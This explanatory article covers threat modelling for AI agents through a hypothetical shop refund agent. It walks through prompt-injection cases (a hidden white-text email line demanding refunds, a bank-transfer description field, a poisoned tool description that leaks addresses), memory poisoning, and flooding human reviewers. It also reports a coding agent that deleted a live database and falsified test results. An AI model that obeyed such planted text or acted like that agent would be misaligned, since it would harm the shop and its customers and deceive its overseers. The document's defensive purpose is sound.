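# Threat-model templates for AI agents: general threat catalogues and how builders adapt them to their own systems

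## What a threat model is, and why builders start from a general one

A threat model is a record of what a system is, what can go wrong with it and what its builders will do about it. Engineers at Microsoft did much of the early work on threat modelling from about 1999, and people now apply it to cars and building controls as well as software. Many teams begin with a general list of threats to systems like theirs and adapt it. Security organisations have started to publish such lists for AI agents, which are software in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through tools. A tool is any function, program or outside service that the agent can call.

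An online shop might put an agent in charge of its customer mailbox. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the agent reads the email, looks up the order, decides whether the shop's policy covers the case, pays the refund and writes back. It has four tools, which read mail, search the order database, issue refunds through a payment provider and send replies. It also has a memory that persists between conversations, where it keeps the refund policy and notes on earlier cases. Refunds above $200 need staff approval, but the agent pays smaller ones by itself from the shop's account. Real products do similar work. Amazon Web Services sells customer-service agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Crocs has a single agent that recommends shoes, tracks orders and handles returns, according to PYMNTS's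 *Crocs Puts One AI Agent in Charge of Sales and Service* (2026).

Suppose the email about the kettle also contains a line of white text on a white background telling any AI assistant to refund the sender's last ten orders as well. If the agent obeys, the shop has suffered a prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads as part of its work, such as an email or a web page. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to a typical case: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. Here the user is the shop and the outside source is whoever writes in. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda has already found phishing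 emails that target both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

### Four questions and a diagram

Most current threat modelling follows four questions, which Adam Shostack, a former Microsoft engineer, worked out between 2006 and 2014:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains why the exact wording of the questions matters. "Working on" limits a team to the part it is changing now, while "building" would include everything the company already runs. The third question leaves out the word "fix" because a team can also redesign a feature, accept a risk or pass it to someone else. The shop could cap the size of automatic refunds, stop the agent from sending refunds to a new card, insure itself against fraud, or decide that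 a few wrongful $20 refunds cost less than the staff time to prevent them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which Shostack wrote with fourteen other practitioners, changes the last question to "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack thinks this wording helps organisations that are just starting, but that "good enough" is hard to judge and draws attention away from whether the work improves over the years.

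Teams usually answer the first question with a data flow diagram, which shows processes (running programs), data stores, external entities and the data flows between them. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines an external entity as anything outside the team's direct control, such as a user or another company's service. The notation dates from the 1970s. Trust boundaries were added later, and the Shostack + Friends Blog calls them critical for security. A trust boundary is a dashed line that marks where data or commands pass between parts of a system that the builders trust to different degrees. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, calls that cross the line often need authentication and authorisation, and the receiving side may have to check the data or refuse it.

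A first sketch of the refund agent has one process (the agent), two data stores (orders and memory) and three external entities (the customer, the payment provider and the staff member who approves large refunds). Five two-way arrows connect the agent to each of the other components. Trust boundaries separate the agent from the customer and from the payment provider.

The sketch doesn't show where the order database gets its data. *Threat Modeling*, an article in which Hernan, Lambert and colleagues set out Microsoft's approach for outside developers, tells readers to be suspicious of data that appears from nowhere. In the shop, the checkout page fills the database, and customers type some of the data themselves, including a gift message of up to 300 characters. The agent will read that message every time it looks up the order.

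### STRIDE

The best-known aid for the second question is STRIDE, a set of six categories from Microsoft. Each category is the failure of a property that a secure system should have.

| Category | Property that fails | Example in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger writes from an address that resembles a customer's, and the agent discusses the order with them |
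| Tampering | Integrity | An attacker gets a false note into the agent's memory: "refunds need no proof of purchase" |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having asked for a refund, and the shop has no log that links the payment to an email |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A reply to one customer includes another customer's home address |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone sends thousands of long emails, and real customers wait while the agent works through them |
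| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A person with no right to pay out the shop's money gets the agent to do it |

A team can go through the diagram element by element. Hernan and colleagues assign tampering, information disclosure and denial of service to every data flow and data store, spoofing and repudiation to every external entity, and all six categories to every process. The first sketch of the refund agent therefore produces 15 questions about the flows, 6 about the stores, 6 about the entities and 6 about the agent, for a total of 33. The checkout page adds a process and two flows, which brings the total to 45. The team can work through these in an afternoon, and doing so makes them examine the uninteresting parts of the system too.

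The hidden line in the kettle email is hard to classify, though, because nobody altered the message in transit and the sender may have used their real name. Elevation of privilege fits best, since an outsider ends up spending the shop's money. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that publishes free security advice, uses an older term for this, the "confused deputy", which means a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own. A developer who knows the term will find the threat under STRIDE, but one who doesn't may read "elevation of privilege", think only of administrator passwords and miss it. Microsoft recommends STRIDE to novices but warns that it can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will reveal.

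### Method, catalogue and template

STRIDE is a method for looking for threats and contains no findings about any class of system. MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools*, from a reference site for web developers, lists STRIDE among the frameworks that offer categories to help people structure their answers to "what can go wrong".

A threat catalogue lists threats that other people have already found. Each entry describes one threat and usually some controls, the measures that make it less likely or less harmful. One entry in OWASP's guide is "memory poisoning", in which an attacker puts false data into an agent's memory and the agent later acts on it. STRIDE would have led the shop to ask whether anyone could tamper with the memory. The catalogue adds that attackers can do this through ordinary conversation, and that a team can respond by validating what enters memory and keeping sessions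 separate.

A template combines a catalogue, a reference architecture and guidance for adapting them to a particular case. A reference architecture is a generic diagram of the components that systems of one class share. OWASP's guide is a template in this sense. It deliberately follows no single method, on the grounds that methods can put off newcomers, and leaves readers to choose one that suits their organisation. The shop can therefore run STRIDE over its own diagram first and then check the catalogue for threats it missed, or work in the opposite order.

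### Why teams reuse threat knowledge

The simplest reason to start from a general threat model is that few teams have the expertise to do without one. A team working unaided is limited by what its members know and, as Hernan and colleagues add, by what they "happen to remember" at the time. Even specialists have gaps in their knowledge of prompt injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reports in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security professionals with a background in web applications mistake it for a relative of SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Prompt injection lacks the reliable fix that SQL injection has, so the mistake leads people to buy or build the wrong defence. Two developers at an online shop are unlikely to work this out for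 themselves, but they can learn it from a paragraph in a catalogue.

Reuse also depends on systems resembling one another. OWASP's architecture for a single agent has an application, one or more language models, the services the application calls, storage for long-term memory and other sources of data. The refund agent and a travel-booking agent both have all of these, so a weakness in the memory of one is worth checking for in the other. One of OWASP's scenarios for memory poisoning is close to the shop's case. An attacker corrupts the shared memory of a customer-service application with false refund policies, and other agents that consult the memory then apply them.

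A general catalogue also gives threats shared names. Shostack observes that executives and engineers without a common language talk past each other about what can go wrong. If the shop is buying its agent, it can ask three vendors, "Have you tested for memory poisoning?" and compare their answers. Without the shared name, it would have to describe the attack each time and hope that every vendor understood it the same way.

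These are reasons to expect catalogues to help, and researchers have run experiments to test whether they do. Practitioners also have reservations. In *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers*, Onofri (2025), who leads security work at the web standards body W3C, applies the four questions to an agent and recommends several ready-made frameworks. He cautions, however, that people learn threat modelling by doing it and that importing finished models is no replacement.

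### What general wording leaves out

A catalogue entry has to make sense for every system in its class, so it cannot mention the details that determine how dangerous the threat is in any one of them. The Dutch bank bunq, for example, has an assistant in its app that answers customers' questions about their accounts. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, found that an attacker could reach the assistant through the description field of a bank transfer. Anyone could send a customer two cents with instructions in that field, and the assistant would read them when the customer next asked about recent transactions. A catalogue entry on indirect prompt injection covers this case in principle but is unlikely to name the description field, so a team that thinks of transaction records as the bank's own data could wrongly conclude that the entry does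 not apply.

The gift message is the shop's equivalent. The order database looks safe on the diagram because it is on the shop's side of the trust boundary, and only someone who knows the checkout form will realise that strangers write some of its contents. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* makes the general point that threat modelling works only on the system as it really operates, and that design documents tend to show a simplified version.

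Every kind of software has this problem. Agents make it worse, first because the model's output determines the next step at run time. In a conventional refund program, a developer can read the code and confirm that no payment occurs before the order check. The refund agent's steps have no fixed sequence. With four tools and six calls, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible sequences. Most are pointless, but nobody can rule them out by reading the code. Some do harm even though every call is permitted, such as when the agent looks up one customer's order and then sends the details to another customer. The same email may also produce different behaviour on different days, since a model's output varies from run to run. How much of this applies depends on the build. OWASP notes that agents range from hard-coded workflows to fully conversational ones. Two shops could draw the same diagram even if one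 used the model only to sort emails into types and the other left every decision to it. A catalogue entry that was urgent for the second shop could be minor for the first.

The other difficulty is that instructions and data reach the model as one stretch of text. SQL injection can be prevented because a database keeps commands and values apart. A language model, David C explains, only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and enforces no boundary between its developer's text and a stranger's. Once the email is in the prompt, the model therefore doesn't enforce the trust boundary that the shop drew between the customer and the agent. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises builders to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent has.

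A clean separation would not solve the shop's problem either, because a customer's email is supposed to make the agent do something. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an emailed request for a travel refund which states that the head of department has approved it. Nothing in the wording shows whether this is an attack. The agent should act on the request if the approval is real and refuse it if not, and it has to check the company's records to find out. A defence that made the agent disregard everything in the email would block the honest request along with the false one.

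David C passes on a simple design rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, the rule would disable the refund agent, whose job is to read strangers' emails and pay refunds to some of them. The shop therefore has to decide which actions a stranger's email can trigger. It might allow refunds only to the card used for the purchase, only for orders under the sender's email address, and only up to the purchase price, and enforce these limits with ordinary code outside the model. Writing those limits requires knowing how the shop takes payment and recognises its customers.

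## The parts of a template: OWASP's reference threat model for agents

OWASP published its guide to agent threats in February 2025 and version 1.1 in December. The guide is worth studying closely because other organisations build on it. When announcing a shorter ranked list, OWASP (2025) reported that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft now refer to the guide or embed it. The guide begins with a reference architecture and names for common kinds of agent. It then lists 17 threats, groups the controls into six playbooks, and ends with example threat models for a few imagined products.

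### The reference architecture and the patterns

The single-agent architecture maps an agent's capabilities, such as planning, memory and tool use, onto the components a team deploys. OWASP points out that planning is rarely a separate component, because most builders put it inside the application. The team therefore can't put a barrier around the planner alone and can only control what enters and leaves the application.

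The output includes tool calls. The application may call a function itself or run a call that the model returns as text. If the refund agent's model returns a request to refund order 4417, the application can enforce the shop's refund limits before sending any money.

The architecture lists data sources, such as document stores, separately from tools, though OWASP notes that they could also be classed as tools. If the shop's team treats the order database as a tool, they will find a scenario in which a tool's output contains hidden instructions, as the gift message could, but if they treat it as a document store, they will find a short warning and a reference to a different OWASP list. The components also include no people, although two of the 17 entries concern attacks on people, so a team that copied the list would have to add the staff member who approves refunds above $200.

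For systems with several agents, another diagram adds messages between agents and, optionally, a coordinating agent that assigns work. The shop might use one agent to read mail and another to pay refunds, with neither able to do the other's job. This would protect the refund tool only as long as the mail-reading agent did not copy an attacker's words into its messages to the refund agent.

OWASP then names ten agent patterns. It gives returns processing as an example of a "task-oriented agent", and the refund agent also fits "human-in-the-loop collaboration" because staff approve the large payments. A "reflective agent" criticises and revises its own output. The names are meant to make discussion easier, but the guide doesn't link them to the threats, so the team has to do that itself. For example, one scenario under goal manipulation traps an agent in endless self-analysis, which is mainly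 a danger for reflective agents.

### The 17 entries

Each entry has a number, a name, a short description and a list of controls. A later chapter of the guide describes each threat in more detail and adds two to six attack scenarios for each, 66 in all. In that chapter, OWASP groups the threats under six questions that help a team decide which ones apply. The table below groups them by the component they attack.

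| Component | Entry | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | T5 Cascading hallucination attacks | The model makes up a fact, and later steps or other agents build on it |
| Planning | T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve |
| Planning | T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | The agent breaks rules or misleads people on the way to its goal |
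| Memory | T1 Memory poisoning | An attacker plants false data that the agent acts on later |
| Tools | T2 Tool misuse | An attacker gets the agent to do harm with tools it has permission to use |
| Tools | T11 Unexpected remote code execution and code attacks | The agent writes or runs code that serves an attacker |
| Permissions and identity | T3 Privilege compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions |
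| Permissions and identity | T9 Identity spoofing and impersonation | An attacker poses as a user or an agent, or steals an agent's credentials |
| Computing resources | T4 Resource overload | An attacker uses up processing power, memory or paid services |
| Logs | T8 Repudiation and untraceability | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did |
| People | T10 Overwhelming the human in the loop | Reviewers receive more requests than they can examine |
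| People | T15 Human manipulation | An attacker uses people's trust in the agent to mislead them |
| Links between agents | T12 Agent communication poisoning | False information spreads through agents' messages |
| Links between agents | T13 Rogue agents | A malicious or compromised agent works among the others |
| Links between agents | T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | A person exploits the way agents delegate to and trust one another |
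| Links between agents | T16 Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in the protocols that connect agents and tools |
| Bought-in parts | T17 Supply chain compromise | A model, library or tool from outside brings in a flaw or malicious code |

Prompt injection has no entry of its own, although many of the attacks begin with it. OWASP covers it in another list, as a threat to any application with a language model. In the agent threat model, it appears as a route to other harms, including tool misuse, goal manipulation and impersonation.

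The title of T16 is also misleading, because the entry covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. A shop with a single agent might skip anything called "inter-agent", even if its agent reaches the payment provider through MCP.

### Memory poisoning

Memory is useful to both agents and attackers because it outlasts a conversation. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until its memory records chartered flights as free. The agent then books them without payment. In *Agentic Security* (2026), Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the OWASP group behind the guide, describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text still affected the model's behaviour weeks later.

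These attacks exploit retrieval, which, according to *The Price of Safety* (2026), ranks stored memories by their similarity to the current question without checking whether they are trustworthy. A planted note that reads "cracked kettles: refund without a photo" would rank near the top the next time someone wrote in about a cracked kettle.

The first control in the entry is "memory content validation", which the playbook expands into scanning new memories for anomalies. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) shows in more detail what a developer would have to build. Its system gives each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1 and stores it only if the score is high enough. When the agent searches its memory, the system lowers the trust scores of older entries, discards any whose score has fallen below a threshold, filters out known attack patterns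 and ranks the rest by similarity and trust combined.

Marking down old entries could hide genuine policy notes from the shop's agent, though it makes sense where old information is more likely to be wrong. Suppose trust halves every 30 days and the threshold is 0.5. A genuine policy note that started at 0.9 falls to 0.45 after 30 days, and the agent stops retrieving it, while a fake note added yesterday at 0.6 is still available. The shop would do better to keep its refund policy in a file that only staff can edit and use the agent's memory for case notes.

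Even a good check on each record can fail. *MemPoison* (2026) describes harm that arises only when the agent retrieves several plausible fragments together. An attacker could plant "repeat customers don't need to send photos" in one conversation and "anyone with two orders is a repeat customer" in another, and both might pass inspection. Other records stay dormant until an ordinary event triggers them. A team with a prompt-injection filter still can't cross off this entry, because *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

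OWASP advises keeping different users' sessions separate. If the shop separated every conversation, there would be little reason to give the agent a memory. The shop could instead file each case note under one customer and load it only when that customer writes. An attacker could still lie about their own history, but the lie would not affect how the agent treats anyone else.

### Tool misuse

In tool misuse, the agent stays within its permissions. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker manipulates a booking system's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. In another, a customer-service agent looks up the records of valuable customers and sends the data out through its email tool. Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts the command "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker tricks the agent into treating current records as old, so it deletes them and emails the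 affected data to an outsider.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of threat deserves priority. In the 2026 edition of OWASP's separate list for language-model applications, the third-ranked risk is "excessive agency", which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the record of real incidents agree most clearly.

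The controls for T2 include checks before each call, limits on how often the agent can use a tool, and logs. The hidden line in the kettle email is an instruction to issue ten refunds at once, so a limit on refunds per customer would prevent most of the damage.

Limits are less effective against leaks. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that checks permissions without examining the content or quantity of the data cannot prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. The shop's reply tool is such a destination, because the agent has to be able to write to customers. A permission check cannot distinguish a reply that contains a stranger's address from one that contains the recipient's own. The shop needs code that reads the reply and compares any address or order number in it with the recipient's records. The entry's "pre-execution validation" could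 include this comparison, but a developer could also follow the entry by implementing only a permission check, which would not prevent the leak.

### Privilege compromise and the confused deputy

Privilege compromise begins with badly managed permissions. Agents make this easier because they can acquire permissions as they work, from a user's session, a service credential or another agent. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a coding assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a service that stores software projects. When the assistant hands over a task to a less privileged agent, the token leaks to that agent. An attacker can then ask the second agent to use the token to make a private project public.

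OWASP discusses the confused deputy in the same context. In the classic case, which Hardy described in 1988 and *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells, the deputy was a compiler. It had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory, and it let users choose a file name for debugging output. A user gave it the name of a billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the file, which the user had no permission to change.

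*Proof-of-Continuity* turns the case into a definition. Let *U* be a user, *D* a deputy, and (*o*, *r*) a privilege, meaning a right *r* over an object *o*. A confused deputy occurs when:

1. *U* does not have (*o*, *r*);
2. *D* has (*o*, *r*);
3. *U* sends *D* a request;
4. *D* exercises (*o*, *r*) as a consequence of the request.

Here the customer is *U*, the refund agent is *D*, and the right to pay money out of the shop's account is (*o*, *r*). All four conditions hold if the agent obeys the kettle email, but they also hold for every legitimate refund, because no customer has the right to pay themselves from the shop's account.

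The definition becomes useful only when the shop defines its privileges in more detail. It could grant each customer the right to one refund, to the original card, for an order that arrived damaged. The sender of the kettle email would then have that right for the kettle but not for ten earlier orders that arrived intact. A permission system can't establish that the kettle was broken, so someone still has to check.

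To prevent confused deputies, OWASP recommends giving the agent only the permissions its task requires (least privilege) and checking that the user who submits a prompt is authorized to request the action. The check works well in an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026). An employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent can open the personnel database but the employee can't, so the agent should apply the employee's permissions and refuse.

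It works less well when the instruction comes from a document. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only, and the finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can confirm who is calling, but it cannot detect that a line in an email caused the call. Checking the user's authority might not help either, since the user may well have the right to make payments.

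Delegation adds to the difficulty because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, language models generally don't question the authority behind a prompt. An agent with permissions may therefore accept a request from an agent that lacks them. The same framework warns against checking permissions only when a task begins. If staff withdraw a permission halfway through a long task, the change has to interrupt the agents already at work.

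Authors also use "confused deputy" in different senses. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it to an agent that uses legitimate authority in a way nobody intended, which would be tool misuse in OWASP's catalogue. The useful question for the shop is whether the agent should have had the permission at all. If an attacker gets the agent to pay a bogus refund, removing permissions won't solve the problem, because paying refunds is the agent's job. If an attacker gets it to change the shop's bank details, which it could do only because someone gave it an administrator's key to the payment provider, the solution is a narrower key.

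### Overwhelming the human reviewer

Human approval is a common defense against the threats above, and T10 covers how attackers defeat it. In OWASP's scenario for an agent that handles staff expenses, an attacker uses prompt injection to send reviewers thousands of low-priority requests. The tired reviewers then approve large fraudulent expenses without reading them.

This could take little effort. Suppose the shop receives 400 refund requests a day, 20 of them above $200, and each review takes two minutes. The reviewer needs 40 minutes a day. An attacker who submits 300 false claims above $200 raises that to 10 hours and 40 minutes.

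OWASP suggests ranking requests by risk, approving low-risk ones automatically, spreading the work among reviewers, limiting the number of notifications and giving reviewers short AI-written explanations. Most of these controls would help on a normal day but are weaker under attack. Someone who knows or guesses the $200 threshold can ask for $199. OWASP also doesn't address what happens to requests beyond the notification limit. If the agent approves them, the attacker gets paid, and if it holds them, honest customers have to wait.

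The explanations may be the riskiest suggestion, because they come from a system an attacker may already have compromised. Sotiropoulos describes an assistant that calls a supplier payment safe because "policy requirements were verified". A poisoned memory has influenced the verification, and the finance officer approves a fraudulent payment. The shop's reviewer should see the customer's email, the order and the photo as well as the agent's summary.

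Other entries add to the queue of actions awaiting human review. The controls for T7 include human confirmation of high-risk actions, and those for T11 include human review of some AI-generated code. Playbook 3 calls for explicit user approval whenever a tool performs a financial function. If the shop's staff had to approve all 400 refunds, they would spend 13 hours and 20 minutes a day doing so, even with no attacker involved. Playbook 5 recommends automating low-risk approvals, so a team that adopts both playbooks has to decide for itself which payments count as low-risk.

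### The playbooks

The six playbooks (five, according to their introduction) regroup the controls by kind of threat. The playbooks cover reasoning, memory, tools and supply chains, identity and permissions, human reviewers, and communication between agents. Each has a step for prevention, one for response and one for monitoring, which OWASP labels proactive, reactive and detective.

The memory playbook is the best example of this arrangement. Before an attack, the team scans new memories, records where each one came from and limits how long the agent keeps them. If something looks wrong, the team restores an earlier snapshot. Over the longer term, it tracks how stored knowledge changes and which sources the changes came from. A developer could turn much of this into a task list, including restoring snapshots, which is easy to overlook until it's needed.

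Elsewhere, the labels are unreliable. The playbook for tools lists user approval of financial actions as "reactive", although its purpose is to prevent unapproved payments. Limits on simultaneous changes to a system appear under "detective", although they are also preventive. A team looking for preventive controls would miss both if it read only the proactive steps.

The playbook for human reviewers is the thinnest. Six of its thirteen measures are copied word for word from the playbook on reasoning, and these six are its only reactive and detective steps. They track changes in the agent's goals, protect logs and record when people overrule the agent, but none responds to an overloaded reviewer. The shop could add its own measure, such as pausing all payments above $200 when more than 50 requests are waiting.

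### What the guide leaves out

OWASP limits the 17 entries to threats specific to agents. It says builders must address other threats too, and refers them to six other publications. Three are its own Top 10 lists for web applications, APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another) and language-model applications. The others are the OWASP AI Exchange, MITRE ATLAS and a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST.

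A builder who used only the agent guide would therefore have an incomplete threat model. The shop's order search might run on a web service that returns any order to anyone who supplies its number. An attacker could then read the whole database without writing to the agent. A team working from T1 to T17 could easily miss this ordinary API flaw. The shop might also have put the payment provider's password in the agent's standing instructions, and a persistent customer could get the model to reveal it. The list for language-model applications covers that mistake. Its 2026 edition advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover such instructions, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

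The agent guide cites risks by their numbers in the 2025 edition of the language-model list, and some of those numbers have changed in the 2026 ranking given in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Number eight in the 2025 edition is weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that many systems use to search documents and memory. In the 2026 ranking, those weaknesses are ninth, and number eight is the exposure of hidden instructions. Excessive agency, which the entries for tool misuse and privilege compromise cite as number six, is now third. Each reference includes the year, so readers can tell which edition to look up.

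The guide is also inconsistent about supply chains. Its introduction to the threats says that OWASP added no new supply-chain threat, because the language-model list already has one, but a few pages later the guide lists supply chain compromise as T17.

The guide follows no single method, partly because of the same concern with scope. OWASP also did not want to deter newcomers, and it argues that STRIDE and PASTA, another established method, grew out of conventional security and need extending or mapping to AI. MAESTRO extends STRIDE to agents by examining a system in layers, but it also covers conventional application and machine-learning threats, and OWASP wanted to concentrate on agents. A team should still use a method alongside the guide, because the guide does not go through every element of a diagram as STRIDE does, so a team could consider all 17 entries without asking how the checkout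 page fills the order database.

### The entries as reusable text

Teams copy catalogue entries into their own documents and task lists, so the wording has to make sense outside the catalogue. The scenarios do this best. For example, a team can turn "An attacker tricks the agent into reserving 500 seats instead of one" into a test for the refund agent by changing only the nouns. The descriptions and controls make sense on their own less consistently.

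Tool misuse (T2) and goal manipulation (T6) overlap. OWASP places agent hijacking, in which an agent takes in manipulated data and then performs unintended actions, under both. In one tool misuse scenario, an attacker changes the agent's goal so that it runs a malicious command, and two others begin with poisoned memory. The kettle email fits T2 and T6 equally well, so two developers could record it under different numbers. A count of incidents by entry would then be of little use.

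A team can manage the overlap by treating goal manipulation (T6) as the cause and tool misuse (T2) as the effect. The attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, and the agent then issues refunds. Separating the two also helps the team decide where to focus its effort. OWASP suggests countering T6 with a second model that watches the agent for changes of goal, but the hidden line may mislead that model too if it reads the same email. The shop's refund limits, which address T2, apply regardless of what the email contains.

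T7, misaligned behaviour, has two incompatible descriptions. In the main table, it arises "without direct malicious input". In the longer account, it occurs when attackers exploit prompt injection or when the agent evades constraints to reach a goal, and an example for office assistants is plainly an injection attack. A team needs very different defences depending on whether there is an attacker. Filtering incoming email might stop an injected instruction, but it would not stop an agent from approving doubtful refunds because the shop told it to keep customers happy.

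OWASP lists some examples under the wrong threat. Under supply chain compromise, it includes an incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results. OWASP attributes the incident to poor separation between testing and live systems, tools without isolation and unchecked prompts, none of which is a compromised part from a supplier. Sotiropoulos uses the same incident to illustrate rogue agents.

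Of the template's parts, the controls vary most in how specific they are. For goal manipulation, OWASP recommends "planning validation frameworks" and "boundary management for reflection processes". A developer cannot tell from this what to build, what data it would need or how to know when it works. Other controls are specific enough that anyone could check whether a system has them. The playbook for tools recommends destroying a tool's isolated environment after each use, and T15 suggests limiting the agent's ability to print links.

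The threat guide is vague in places partly because OWASP puts concrete technical recommendations in a separate document, the *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025), which it followed with *Securing Agentic Applications V2* in November 2026. A team implementing a control should consult these guides before trying to interpret a phrase like "boundary management".

The licence allows this copying and rewriting, including for commercial use. A company that distributes its adapted version has to credit OWASP, mark its changes and apply the same licence. If a vendor gives customers a threat model built from the guide, those customers may therefore copy and adapt it too.

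## Other ways to organise a catalogue: layers, attacker techniques, ranked risks and protocols

Other catalogues cover many of the same threats as OWASP's guide but sort them by the system layer an attack reaches, the attacker's technique, general importance, or the protocol that connects the system's parts. How a catalogue is sorted affects which threats are easy to find in it.

Suppose the shop gives its refund agent a fifth tool, a parcel tracker from an outside supplier, and connects it through MCP. Every MCP tool comes with a written description, which the model reads to decide when and how to call it. The tracker's description says that the tool finds a parcel by its tracking number. Further down, it instructs the model to look up the shop's 50 latest orders before each call and copy the delivery addresses into an input field named "context". When a customer asks where their kettle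 is, the agent follows the description and sends the supplier 50 addresses. The customer gets a correct answer, so nobody complains. Security researchers call this attack tool poisoning.

### Layers: MAESTRO

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) presents MAESTRO, a method that divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the method.

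| Layer | What it contains | One of its threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model itself | A hidden trigger makes the model behave as an attacker wants |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and the software that feeds them to the model | An attacker alters the data that the agent relies on |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits with which developers build agents | A library contains malicious code |
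| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers or cloud services that run the agent | An attacker uses the machines to mine cryptocurrency |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Logs expose private data |
| 6. Security and compliance | Security measures that apply to all the other layers | An attacker evades an AI agent whose job is to detect attacks |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications and marketplaces where agents meet users and one another | A malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one |

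Working through the layers helps a team remember parts of a system it might otherwise forget. For example, the shop's first diagram left out the logs, which would contain copies of customers' emails and addresses. When the team reached layer 5, it would ask who can read those logs. The layers also roughly match how larger companies divide up the work, which makes it easier to find a person responsible for each threat.

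The threats are unevenly spread, however. Huang lists 50 by layer, and 13 of them are in layer 7, which ranges from tool misuse and goal manipulation to fake marketplace reviews. All seven threats in layer 6 concern AI agents that work as security tools, so a shop without such agents will find nothing there about its own refund limits. None of the seven layers' lists includes prompt injection, which Huang mentions only later, as the typical threat to a conversational agent with few constraints.

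Huang separately lists five cross-layer threats: supply chain attacks, lateral movement (using access to one part of a system to reach another), privilege escalation, data leakage, and misaligned goals that spread from agent to agent. In Huang's example, an attacker exploits a flaw in the infrastructure that runs an agent (layer 4) and uses that access to plant false data in the agent's data store (layer 2), which corrupts the model at its next update (layer 1). Three teams that each looked after one layer could easily miss the connection. The shop rents its model and doesn't train it on its own data, so this attack would stop at layer 2 there.

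The parcel tracker is a cross-layer threat too. The poisoned description arrives with a bought-in component, which Huang would probably place in layer 3. It changes how the agent uses its tools (layer 7) and takes data from the order database (layer 2). The team would record a supply chain attack that causes data leakage, then look for a place to interrupt it. The framework could withhold any tool description no developer had approved. The order search could return only the orders of the customer who wrote in, which would reduce the leak from 50 addresses to one person's. MAESTRO prompts this kind of question well, but only for a team that already knows that a tool's description can carry instructions, which none of the 50 threats mentions.

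### Attacker techniques: MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, organises its ATLAS catalogue around what attackers do. It modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. The entries come from real attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams. In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, such as getting into a system or stealing data. A technique is a way to achieve that aim, and some techniques have more specific sub-techniques.

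ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in the September 2025 release. By May 2026, ATLAS had 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) gives 170 techniques for August, a count that probably includes sub-techniques.

At least 21 entries in the July release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) apply only to agents: 11 techniques and 10 sub-techniques. Several describe how an attacker learns which tools an agent has, what data it can reach and what triggers it. Others cover stealing passwords from an agent's configuration or through its tools, changing the configuration, poisoning tools or the data they return, and luring a web-browsing agent into clicking or copying something harmful. An attacker can also use an agent's tools to send out or destroy data, control a compromised machine through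 an agent already on it, or launch their own agent there. Memory poisoning is a separate entry that MITRE also applies to other generative AI.

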